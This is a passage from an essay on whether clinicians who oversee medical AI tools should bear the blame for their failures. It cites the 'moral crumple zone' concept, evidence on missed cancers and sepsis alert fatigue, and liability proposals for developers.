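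Critics answer that a clinician's presence can disguise how little control she has. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people often can't perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that requiring oversight can make a flawed tool seem acceptable.

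The medical evidence for this criticism is strongest when the AI gives no warning or far too many. In the Nottingham experiment, experienced readers using the AI found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading alone. In Michigan, staff would have had to respond to 38 Epic sepsis alerts for each additional patient they could have treated in time, so blaming a nurse for dismissing the useful one would ignore the other 37 alerts.

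Some defenders accept part of this. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue that oversight requires competence and independent judgement, not just a person's formal presence. They make a conceptual argument and don't test whether clinicians can meet that standard.

The critics have the stronger argument about blame, even where review catches errors. It is reasonable to hold a radiologist responsible for her decision if she had time to compare a flagged area with earlier mammograms. But a ward doctor can't review an alert that never fired, and the maker and the hospital control the alert threshold and how many patients she must cover. If the law holds her responsible anyway, they have less reason to reduce missed cases and false alerts.

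When an autonomous system fails, there is no reviewing clinician to blame. The American Medical Association's position is that developers of such systems should accept liability for their failures and carry insurance. For systems with clinician review, a court could start by asking how many alerts the clinician received that shift, how many were false and how long she had to check each one.
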